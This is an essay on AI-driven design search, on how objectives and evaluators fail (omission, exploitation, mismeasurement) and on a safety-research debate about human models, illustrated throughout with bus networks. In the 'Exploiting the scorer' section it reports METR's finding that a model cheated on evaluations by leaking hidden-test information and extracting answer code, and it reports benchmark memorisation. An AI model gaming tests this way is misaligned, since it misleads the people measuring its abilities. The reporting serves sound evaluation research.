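Google has since turned the system into a product. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced that any Google Cloud customer could use it from July. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a year of uses, including chip circuits, power grids and delivery routes. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its previous ones. Google DeepMind reported these results itself. Google supplies the language models and the search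 machinery. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer has to provide the evaluator because it depends so heavily on the customer's business. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers to express what they want as one score that rises as solutions improve.

Other groups have copied the design, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its own open-source version with two rivals, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. DeepMind is moving towards stricter checking. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal verification, in which a computer proves that a result meets its specification. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes proofs that a program called Lean checks line by line. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una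 IA para las matemáticas*, a short Cuban news report, says that it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The report also mentions critics' objection that people had to supervise and revise the translation of the problems into Lean. A proof checker doesn't verify that the translated statement is the one a mathematician cared about.

All these systems need problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science among the fields that often lack cheap, clear and reliable evaluators. A bus network meets the requirement only in part, because a program can score its trip times, as Holliday's did in Laval, but nobody has a function that predicts how residents will feel about it.

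### Leaving something out

The simplest way for a written objective to fail is to omit something people care about. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new crystals. The system made candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones and by generating random structures. Neural networks estimated the candidates' energy and filtered out the unpromising ones, and a standard physics calculation checked the rest. The criterion was stability, meaning that a crystal would not release energy by breaking up into other known compounds. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. About 380,000 were still stable when the new structures were also compared with one another.

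In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of these compounds in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many in the sample looked like small variations on known compounds. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they reserve for substances with some demonstrated use.

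Only part of this criticism concerns the written objective. Credibility depends on whether anyone could make the compound, which stability was supposed to indicate at least roughly. But the score did not include usefulness, so it didn't penalize a compound for containing promethium, for example, which is radioactive and almost absent from nature. DeepMind can fairly answer that a useful crystal generally has to be stable enough to exist, so a list of stable ones gives chemists a place to start, and that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That supports using GNoME as a filter, but the score doesn't help chemists decide which of the 380,000 are worth making.

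A fast bus network might cut off the cemetery because its objective has the same sort of omission. Optimising harder doesn't fix this and can make it worse, because a route that serves only the cemetery adds driving time, and a thorough search will find the time saved by dropping it.

### Exploiting the scorer

In GNoME's case, the crystals that passed did have the computed property, according to the physics calculation. In other cases, a search raises the score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects dozens of examples. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to move fast, and some of them evolved into tall towers that picked up speed by falling over. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft as they landed, and the search produced a braking force so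 large that it overflowed the simulator's memory and registered as almost none. This earned a perfect score but would have destroyed a real aircraft. The algorithms kept random changes that scored well, and the programs had no concept of a simulator or of cheating.

Language models can look for such loopholes more directly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found so many in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a reliable result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On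 another, it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

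The model did the same things in every row, but the estimate varies by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

This was a test of a model, but it applies to design because a program that has to pass tests is a design, and the tests are its evaluator. An evaluator that records only whether the tests pass would have scored Sol's stolen answers the same as honest solutions. METR could tell them apart because it defines cheating partly by what a task's rules disallow and partly by "the expected evaluation constraints", which are the expectations of the people who set the task. Some of those expectations were in the instructions, and METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. A better-written task might therefore have led to less cheating, but nobody has measured how much less.

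AlphaEvolve's users run into the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that some candidate programs exploited the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data, which raised their scores. AlphaEvolve can't edit that function, which prevents the crudest form of cheating, but programs can still exploit flaws in it.

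A powerful search would probably do something similar when planning bus routes. If the simulator assumes that buses never fill up, the search may put half the city's passengers on a single line, and the simulated trip times will look excellent.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A scorer can also misjudge ordinary designs that nobody has optimised against it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to measure their models. Each problem comes from a fault reported in open-source software. The model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. Most of those tests came with the original programmer's fix.

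OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each. In 59.4 percent, or 82 problems, they found serious faults in the tests or the description:

- 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow. They demanded some detail of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a good fix with a different name failed.
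- 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide. They checked for things the problem didn't ask for. In one, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once, the description covered only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- 5.1 percent had other faults.

OpenAI picked the problems its model found hard, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 percent of the set. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left 19 percent unsolved, so flaws in the tests may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models.

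The faults also meant that models could score higher by remembering the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

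The faulty tests checked for one programmer's solution instead of what any acceptable solution must do. A planner would make the same mistake by scoring new bus networks on how closely they resemble a network that residents liked. A better network would then score lower for being different.

### Hidden tests, constraints and revision

Engineers can reply that these are faults of particular objectives and that people can fix them. They have several tools for this, and some work well, though not against every kind of failure.

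One tool is to hide part of the test from the search. The search can't adapt its designs to the hidden checks, so a design that does well on the visible checks but badly on the hidden ones has probably exploited something. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a version of this for some uses of AlphaEvolve, in which the evaluator scores candidates on data held back from the search. This works only if the tests stay hidden. Sol extracted information about METR's hidden tests, and the answers to SWE-bench were on the internet. Hiding a test also doesn't supply a missing criterion, and it makes a narrow test worse. If the models had been able to see that the test imported `get_annotation`, they could have used that name.

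People can also write down constraints. Google Cloud advises customers to give a program that breaks the rules a score like −10,000, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for it. The same guide recommends partial credit, because "four tests out of five" gives a search more information than "failed". Both are sensible, but they conflict. A bus network that meets four safety rules out of five may be a good starting point for the next round but terrible to build, so a strict check has to follow the search.

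Partial credit brings in weights as well. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays matches. Counting only wins gives the search too little to go on, so the guide adds a bonus for points:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

With w below 1, the bonus is always worth less than one more win, so it only breaks ties. With w at 5, a program that wins 3 matches and takes 90 percent of the points scores 7.5, while one that wins 5 matches and takes 40 percent of the points scores 7. The search would then keep the program with fewer wins. Keeping w below 1 fully solves this problem because everybody agrees that winning is the aim and points are a means to it. In a transit system, short trips and step-free stops are both aims, so the city can't use such a rule to set w.

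The remaining option is revision, in which people run the search, look at the results, correct the objective and run it again. Revision can deal with any failure that somebody notices, including omissions. People did this in most of the successes above. NASA's engineers rewrote their formula when the orbit changed. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and report that the mathematicians repeatedly revised their problem statements. In the team's internal tests, users' first descriptions were not always right, and neither were the set-ups that an AI assistant built from them.

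In these cases, the revisions mostly did bring human judgement back in from outside the system. Nobody could have learned from the old formula that the antenna was now wrong, because only the mission had changed. Bäuerle and colleagues go further, and argue that their mathematicians often did not fully know what they were looking for until they saw some results, a process they call "intentmaking". If they are right, people form part of the standard during revision, as well as transferring what they already had in mind into the code. A council may also form its overall ranking this way, which on Franssen's account it needs before anyone can calculate its weights.

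Some corrections need less human involvement. The AlphaEvolve interface includes an AI agent that scans a new set-up for known ways of cheating, and exact arithmetic catches false results without human review. But people first had to recognise those faults, and the checks only apply those earlier judgements. They don't add new goals. That may be enough in pure mathematics, because nobody needs to revise the evaluator once it captures the definition correctly. The evaluator for a bus network will keep needing revision, because neighbourhoods grow, fares change and residents start to object to things they used to tolerate.

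This doesn't make a model of human values logically necessary, because the evaluator ranks designs without one between revisions. But the quality of the designs depends on people as well as the program. The NASA antenna was good partly because the engineers who worked with the search program knew what the satellites were for.

Getting this knowledge takes a lot of work. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews, and the audit added at least 828 more. After the first round, the benchmark still contained at least 82 faulty problems. Revision also comes too late for some designs. A city can redraw a bus route in a few months, but a badly placed metro tunnel will be there for a century. To catch such mistakes in advance, software would have to treat the written objective as evidence of what its author meant, which would require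 some knowledge of the author.

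## How much a designer must know about people

To work out what its instructions were for, software would need to know something about the people who wrote them. In 2012, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were already arguing about how much it would need to know. They disagreed over whether engineers could build an advanced AI modeled on a route planner.

### A planner that only gives advice

In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data, then displays that action with its likely consequences and the other options that score well. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such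 a program to trick its user, since it has no goal that a trick would serve.

Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky disputed that a tool of this kind ranks its options before it displays any. Yudkowsky's objection was about where the ranking comes from. In an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program. Its first line turns what the user typed into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Karnofsky described this line as "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* quotes the sketch and lists four parts that the sketch leaves unexplained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a good plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

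Explaining a plan can also require knowledge of people. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which chooses a move by searching a tree of billions of positions that nobody could read. To give an understandable explanation, the program has to predict what its audience will understand. Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about its effects, without using its answers to pursue a goal. People would then adjust P, the measure the program maximizes, until the plans looked safe and desirable. This would work well for a bus map, because a program can print the waits and costs for every district without any theory of how councillors think. It would work less well for a plan whose reasons are too long to print, because the program would have to choose what to leave out.

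The route planner avoids most of these difficulties because drivers want something simple and quickly notice a bad route. A council that asks for "a better bus network" has not said what P is. Either people must work that out, as Holliday did when he wrote his cost function for Laval, or the software must, as in Karnofsky's sketch. Karnofsky's tool would not act on the world by itself, but it would still need a model of what the user wants whenever a request was vague.

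Letting people make the final choice doesn't remove the problem either. If the software shows a council three networks out of a million, the council can overrule the software's ranking of those three, but not the ranking that excluded the others.

### Counting bits

In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant's case for caution about human models. He argued that an AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Selecting the right behaviour takes information, which Shah measured in bits. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities. The most useful systems, he argued, will be the ones that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. But a system with that many bits understands people well enough to model them. If engineers prevent a system from modelling people, it will have fewer bits, which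 limits how useful it can be. Shah compared the Siri of the time, which he took to be mostly a set of rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

If there are N candidates and n of them are acceptable, selecting an acceptable one takes log₂(N/n) bits. Suppose a generator proposes 2²⁰ bus networks, or 1,048,576, and exactly one is the network that the city would choose on reflection. Finding it takes 20 bits. A written objective that passes one network in 1,024 leaves 1,024 networks, so it supplies 10 bits if the best network is among them. The other 10 must come from somewhere else:

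- People can supply them by examining the remaining networks and choosing one.
- A learned model can supply them by predicting which one people would choose.
- The city can pick at random and hope to be lucky, with a chance of 1 in 1,024.

A city that only wants an acceptable network needs less. If 32 of the 1,024 survivors would do, 5 more bits are enough.

An objective can also reject many designs without supplying any information about what people want. Suppose 1,024 of the million networks are acceptable. If the objective passes exactly those, it supplies 10 bits, and no more information is needed. If it passes only half of them, along with 512 unacceptable networks, it supplies 9 bits. If it measures something unrelated to acceptability, about one of the 1,024 networks it passes will be acceptable, the same proportion as in the original million, so it supplies no bits.

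Shah also warned that a system can read too much into the bits it has. A preference for plans with few side effects narrows the possibilities only a little, and he worried that a system would treat it as a complete instruction and do nothing. Similarly, if a city's only instruction were to disturb the existing bus stops as little as possible, the software would return the existing network.

Ten yes-or-no questions yield ten bits only if every answer rules out half of the remaining networks. If the council compares two networks at a time and discards the loser, it needs 1,023 comparisons to get from 1,024 networks to one. Now suppose the software arranges the networks in a line from the fastest to the most accessible, on the assumption that the council's preferences are single-peaked along that line. It can ask whether the council prefers number 512 or number 513, discard everything on the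 losing side, and repeat until it finds the favourite after ten answers. Real councillors would need more questions, because they could hardly tell neighbouring networks apart. The assumption about the shape of the council's preferences saves about a thousand questions. It is a very small human model, and it supports Shah's view that knowledge of people makes a system more useful.

### Whether the system has to hold the bits

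Shah's argument is less convincing as a proof that the software must contain the information. The information has to affect which design the city builds, but it can do that from outside the software. When councillors choose among the last 1,024 networks, they supply the final 10 bits, so the software doesn't need to contain them. When engineers write the bits into an objective, the software contains the engineers' conclusions without their reasons, as the gauge that checks drilled holes does. Shah counts implicit human models, and an objective written by people could be one. But if every objective is a human model, the claim that designers need human models becomes trivial again.

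Counting possible designs also overstates how much information people have to supply. If Holliday gives the weight α to two decimal places, there are 101 possible values, and choosing one takes fewer than 7 bits. With a street map, travel data and a simulator, a computer can use that value to pick one network from a million, so computation does most of the selecting. People also had to supply the form of the cost function, which takes some more bits, but they don't have to supply more information when there are more networks to choose from. Shah partly allows for this by saying that the possibilities could be goals instead of behaviours. If we count goals, people need to supply very little information for a bracket but a lot for a public square.

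Shah's argument is most persuasive about how much information people can supply by hand. A council that answers 50 yes-or-no questions provides at most 50 bits. That may be enough for one bus network, but a general assistant keeps receiving new requests, and its users won't answer 50 questions about each. It has to infer most of what they want from other evidence about people, which means it has a human model. Assistants built on language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, have since overtaken rule-based ones, as his argument would lead us to expect. This is weak evidence, though, because they also learned about chemistry, cooking and computer code from the same writing.

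*Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. If so, even a complete record of behaviour can't determine what people want. Suppose residents avoid the night bus. They may dislike it, or they may wrongly believe that it is dangerous, and the ticket data look the same in both cases. However long a system observed the residents, it would still need an assumption about how to interpret their behaviour.

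### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took a position between Shah's and Kumar and Garrabrant's. He argued that methods for making AI safe need partial preferences, and that these are enough. A partial preference is a simple judgement that A is better than B in a particular context. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that the context is meant to be the situation as the person pictured it. For example, a commuter who prefers a late tram to a cancelled one may be picturing an ordinary weekday, not the morning of an exam.

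*Thoughts on Human Models* lists several lines of safety work that don't rely on human modelling, including measures of side effects, methods of containing an AI system, and tools with clear formal specifications. Armstrong replied that most of these need at least a partial specification of what people prefer. For example, a new tram line changes the noise in nearby bedrooms, the price of flats and the position of every pebble under the track. A designer that has to keep side effects small must know that people care about the noise and the prices but not the pebbles.

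Shah criticised the same list for a different reason. He thought these approaches seemed to manage without human models only because the arguments for them were about safety, and that they would need such models to be useful as well. He said tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited. AlphaEvolve's evaluator works to a formal specification, and the system's results suggest that the limit is high in fields where a program can check the answer.

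Knowing one of the council's preferences can be enough to settle another comparison. In the earlier example, network A had 31-minute trips and 92 percent of its stops step-free, while C had 28-minute trips and 70 percent. If the council prefers A to C, and its preferences fit a weighted score, it must value a minute saved at less than about 7.3 percentage points of step-free access. Suppose the generator then proposes network F, with 27-minute trips and 60 percent access. F saves four minutes compared with A but loses 32 points, so it beats A only if a minute is worth more than 8 points. Since the council values a minute at less than that, the evaluator can reject F in favour of A without asking the council again.

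The council's judgement applies to a limited context, a city where most stops would be accessible either way. The council might value a point of access much more highly if only 30 percent of stops had it, and its first judgement doesn't show whether it would. A few partial preferences can therefore rule out many bad designs, but they are less help in finding the best of many good ones. A city planning a bus network could stop well short of Armstrong's own programme, which would collect partial preferences, including people's preferences about their own preferences, and combine them into a utility function covering whole histories of the world.

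### Four difficulties in doing without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on AI systems that don't model people, but they also give four reasons why such systems are hard to build and use.

The first is usefulness, because a system that models people can use their preferences to work out what would be worth doing. If a system doesn't model people, someone has to turn useful jobs into precise tasks that don't refer to people, and only humans or other systems that don't model humans can do that. Engineers with a perfect theorem prover, or a factory that could place every atom exactly, would still have to decide which theorems to prove or what to make. Kumar and Garrabrant don't think it is obvious how these abilities would lead to a good future.

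A closely related difficulty is that written objectives leave things out, so engineers would like to give vague instructions and have the machine work out the details. It is hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling the person who gave the instructions. NASA's engineers did this work themselves when they rewrote their antenna formula, as did mathematicians when they revised their problems for AlphaEvolve. That was practical because they had the expertise to see what was wrong with the results. A city could employ planners to do the same for its bus network, but it would bear the consequences of every omission they missed.

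Implicit human models are harder to deal with because engineers can create them without meaning to. Even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people contains some information about why people set it. A system could learn something about puzzle makers from a collection of puzzles, and it could learn far more about people from transit data. If it were trained on a year of ticket sales, it could work out that most people travel in the morning and the evening, stay at home on certain days, and will walk a long way to avoid a second fare, even though nobody programmed these facts into it. Kumar and Garrabrant also point to work by Shah and colleagues on what can be inferred about people's preferences from the way they have arranged the world. For example, a path worn across a lawn shows where people prefer to walk.

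Some researchers go further and doubt that any practical description of the world is free of human models. Even measuring side effects requires deciding which physical states count as the same, and people tend to decide that according to what matters to them. These researchers may well be right, but avoiding human models could still be worthwhile, because the purpose is to avoid particular dangers, such as software that is good at misleading its judges. A program that stores the times of rush hour is a long way from that. A more practical worry is that engineers who remove every explicit model of people will leave only the implicit ones, which are harder to find and inspect.

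The last difficulty is performance, and it would remain even with a perfect specification. Some human ways of thinking may be the best way to do a job, and a system that copies them may also pick up a lot of information about human preferences. AlphaEvolve's generator, for example, learned to program from human writing. Engineers could replace it with random changes, as in older evolutionary searches, but they would probably get worse programs or need far more computing time.

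These difficulties apply to different parts of a design system. The problems of usefulness and specification are about who supplies the evaluator's standard, while the problem of performance is mostly about the generator. A city could solve the first two by writing an excellent objective and still have a generator that encodes a lot of information about people.

### The task and the source of feedback

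Shah and Garrabrant returned to the subject in a recorded conversation in 2021. By then Shah wanted to rate how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10. His main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on what people want it to do, and much less on whether its feedback comes from people. For example, a system that learns to design better transistors will learn mainly about transistors, even if human engineers grade its work, while a system that learns to sell things will learn about people however its makers train it.

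Shah's example of powerful science without much modelling of people was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It supports his claim about tasks, but unlike most design problems, predicting a protein's shape has a right answer that doesn't depend on human preferences and that scientists can measure in a laboratory. A chemist designing a new protein still has to decide what it should do and which side effects patients would tolerate.

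Garrabrant's main objection concerned training methods in which people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. One such method is iterated amplification, in which a system learns from people who have AI helpers. He argued that even if the task is pure physics, the people who oversee the reasoning bring much of what it is to be human into the training. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, but nobody has a neat, human-independent rule for judging reasoning, so feedback on process adds information about the people who give it.

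He still thought the task mattered more. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that process feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only about 1 percent in a sales or marketing system. The two guesses are consistent if process feedback adds a roughly fixed amount. In made-up units, a physics system might go from 1 to 10 and a marketing system from 1,000 to 1,010. Neither of them offered data on how much a real system learns about its overseers.

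The kind of feedback also affects how much a system learns about the people giving it. Garrabrant suggested that feedback might contain little information about people if they followed a sufficiently reliable procedure to produce it. Suppose planners train a transit system by counting the step-free stops in each network. The system learns to count stops, and perhaps a little about the mistakes planners make when they are tired. If the same planners instead grade the same networks on how sensible they seem, the system learns much more about the planners, because the grades depend on what they find sensible.

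The two also disagreed about how much anyone could achieve without learning from people. Shah expected that a system which had to discover general scientific reasoning would need something like a rerun of evolution, and that copying human reasoning would be much easier. Garrabrant replied that engineers could build in some of what is known about good decision-making without copying how humans make decisions. He cared more about oversight than about effort, because he thought people could more easily check a system that never reasons about humans.

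### From proofs to open-ended research

Garrabrant also suggested concentrating on problems that a computer could in principle solve by brute force. This gives a rough test for any design task, which is whether software with unlimited computing power could find the best design without asking anyone anything. It could for Go, because the rules determine who wins. For most design work, the answer depends on how much people have already written down.

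| Task | What a program can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Whether the proof is correct | Whether the theorem is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| A bracket | Which shape is stiffest for given loads and a given amount of metal | Which loads to allow for, and how much metal the part is worth |
| A transit system | Trip times, running costs, number of step-free stops | How to trade these off, for whom, and what the list has left out |
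| Open-ended research | Whether the code runs and the calculations are right | Whether the question was worth asking, and whether the result answers it |

Proofs come closest to being something an AI could judge without a model of people. A checker such as Lean can establish whether a formal proof is correct without one. But it can't determine which of a hundred correct proofs a mathematician should read first. That depends on what other mathematicians are trying to understand, and a theorem can be true and new but interest none of them.

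Designing a bracket requires slightly more input from people, but they can supply it as a few numbers before the search begins. With those numbers fixed, unlimited computing power would find the best shape. It would not be enough for a transit system, for two reasons. The council may not know which trade-offs it would accept until it sees some networks, so it can't write them all down beforehand. The simulator also has to predict how people will travel, so the task requires some knowledge of human behaviour even if the evaluator contains nothing about values.

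Open-ended research requires more knowledge of people, even though its subject may have nothing to do with them. Suppose a laboratory asks AI agents to find out why one kind of battery loses its charge faster than another. The agents could run the simulations and get every calculation right. Experts might still reject the work because the agents had simulated a temperature at which nobody uses the batteries, or had explained a difference too small to matter to anyone.

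A rejection like this might mean that the agents reasoned badly about the science, which a better model of their judges would not fix. It wouldn't prove that they failed because they didn't know what researchers value. Whatever the cause, a program that checked only the code and the calculations would have passed the work.

Shah put sales and marketing at the far end of his scale. An advertisement has to persuade people, so its designer must predict how they will react. A good research result only has to meet standards that people hold, and those standards are partly about the world. An experiment that measures the wrong thing is bad even if every reviewer likes it. A designer of experiments therefore needs to know less about reviewers' psychology than a designer of advertisements needs to know about customers' psychology, although a program can't supply the whole standard for judging either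 kind of design.

Most large projects include tasks that require different amounts of knowledge about people. For a new tram line, a city could have software design the seat brackets with no data about passengers except their weight. The timetable requires data about when people travel. The choice of which streets to serve depends on what residents will put up with, and much of that isn't recorded anywhere until they see a plan or trams start running past their homes.

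## Judging by feedback from users

Residents who can't describe a good tram line in advance can often tell which of two plans they prefer. A design system can use such judgements, but the timing matters. People can state their preferences as weights before the search, compare designs as the generator produces them, or wait until the search is over and pick from the designs that no other design dominates.

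### Before, during and after the search

Stewart and colleagues describe three ways designers intervene in topology optimisation. Some fix the number and position of a part's holes before the software runs. Some inspect a preliminary shape, thicken the struts that worry them and let the software continue. Others refine the outline of the finished shape by hand.

Weights that people state in advance are a specified objective and have the same strengths and faults. Geiger (2008), in *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure*, notes that this approach demands a lot of information, because people have to supply enough to combine several criteria into one score. People may not have that information. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) points out that they can find it hard to define their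 preferences before they have seen a feasible design. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of ways to help people choose, they often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose.

If people choose after the search, the software doesn't need a model of their values. To discard the dominated designs, it needs only a list of criteria and which direction is better on each. Of the three networks in the earlier example, it would discard B and show the council A and C. The council then picks one without entering its reasons into the software.

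But the list of survivors can be very long. Suppose a generator proposes a million networks, and their scores on the different criteria are unrelated. On average, about 14 of them are undominated with two criteria, about 100 with three, and about 1,900 with five. Conflicting criteria make the list longer. No council will study 1,900 bus networks, and cutting the list to a dozen again requires a standard for judging which networks are better.

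Some design criteria are feelings, such as comfort. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) describes software that adjusts an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. The software looked for settings where neither energy use nor comfort could be improved without making the other worse. Instruments measured energy use, but only the wearers could rate comfort, on a scale from 1 to 5. The software therefore had to model what felt comfortable before it could identify those settings. In pilot tests, wearers often changed their minds about comfort, so the researchers let them revise their ratings.

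Asking people during the search avoids the long list and lets them learn what is possible before they commit. But as Geiger observes, somebody has to be there to answer.

### Choosing by eye, and getting tired

Interactive evolution, an early method that asks users for feedback during the search, also works without a model of human values. A program shows a screenful of designs, and a person marks the ones she likes. The program alters and recombines those, then shows her the next screenful. She judges the designs, and the program's only record of her taste is the designs she selected. By 2001, when Hideyuki Takagi surveyed the field, researchers had applied the method to pictures, music and the fitting of hearing aids.

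Takagi regarded users' fatigue as the main remaining problem. An evolutionary search such as Holliday's can score thousands of bus networks without a break, but a planner who judges 20 networks in each of 20 rounds is probably judging less carefully by the 400th. Fatigue and inconsistency are still among the reasons Stewart and colleagues give for calling human evaluation a bottleneck.

Feedback during the search can work without a model of what people want, but users have to give a great many answers. Most later systems therefore fit a model to predict some of those answers, so that they need fewer from users.

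### What a choice between two networks reveals

The usual model goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each design a number, u, for how much the person values it, and turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

If two designs have the same u, the person is equally likely to choose either. If the u of design a is higher by 1, she chooses a 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, so adding 10 to every u doesn't change them.

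To see how this works for a city, take the weighted score from the earlier example, in which w is the number of percentage points of step-free access that one minute is worth to the council. Suppose that

u = 0.25 × (percentage of step-free stops − w × average trip in minutes)

The factor of 0.25 sets how reliably the council's choices follow its values. A larger factor would mean fewer mistakes. Software can estimate this factor as well, but here it stays fixed. Nobody knows w, so the software starts with five possible values, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and treats them as equally likely. The council then makes three choices:

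1. It prefers network A (31 minutes, 92 percent) to network C (28 minutes, 70 percent).
2. It prefers a network with 26-minute trips and 65 percent access to one with 30-minute trips and 85 percent.
3. It prefers a network with 33-minute trips and 90 percent access to one with 29-minute trips and 62 percent.

If the council never made mistakes, these choices would show that w is below 7.3, above 5 and below 7. The Bradley–Terry rule allows for mistakes, so each choice only makes some values of w more likely than others. If w is 6, A is ahead of C by 0.25 × (22 − 18) = 1, and the council had a 73 percent chance of choosing A. If w is 10, A is behind by 2, and the chance was 12 percent. The software multiplies the probability of each value of w by the chance of the council's choice if that value were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

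| w | At the start | After choice 1 | After choice 2 | After choice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 31% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 29% | 19% | 31% |
| 6 | 20% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 9% | 1% |

After three answers, the software can predict choices between networks the council has never seen. If a network saves five minutes and gives up 10 points of access, the council has about a 94 percent chance of choosing it, so there is little point in asking. If a network saves three minutes and gives up 15 points, the chance is only 57 percent, so asking about it would be much more useful.

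A u of this form is a weighted sum, so it assumes that a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) calls this a strong assumption. It fails if, for example, a council insists on at least 80 percent access. Asking the council more questions won't fix that, and the software needs a more flexible u.

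### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. A program estimates how good each untested setting is and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to decide what to test next. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the program runs each test by asking a person which of two options she prefers.

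Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used the method to fit a hip exoskeleton to five people. Six numbers describe how hard the motors push at each point of a stride. There is no formula for how good that should feel, but a wearer can say which of two settings she prefers. The program went round this loop:

1. Fit u with its uncertainty. The program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets u take almost any smooth shape and assumes that similar settings have similar values. The uncertainty is small near settings the wearer has tried and large elsewhere. (Liu and colleagues turned differences in u into probabilities with a slightly different curve from Bradley and Terry's.)
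2. Choose the next pair. The program gives each candidate a score, which is its estimated u plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks candidates that score highest.
3. Ask. The wearer walks with both settings and names the better one. If she can't tell them apart, the program records one vote for each, which leaves the estimates alone but reduces the uncertainty.
4. Refit u with the new answer, and go back to step 2.

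The bonus in step 2 keeps the program from settling on a design too early. Suppose a familiar bus network has an estimated u of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a less familiar one has 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.8. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the less familiar network scores 2.3 and the familiar one 2.2, so the planners see the less familiar one. If the bonus is half the uncertainty, the familiar network scores higher, at 2.1 to 1.9. Liu and colleagues chose one setting in each pair with a large bonus and the other with a small one, and shrank both bonuses as the answers came in. They also kept every setting within safety limits they had fixed beforehand, so part of the standard was a written constraint.

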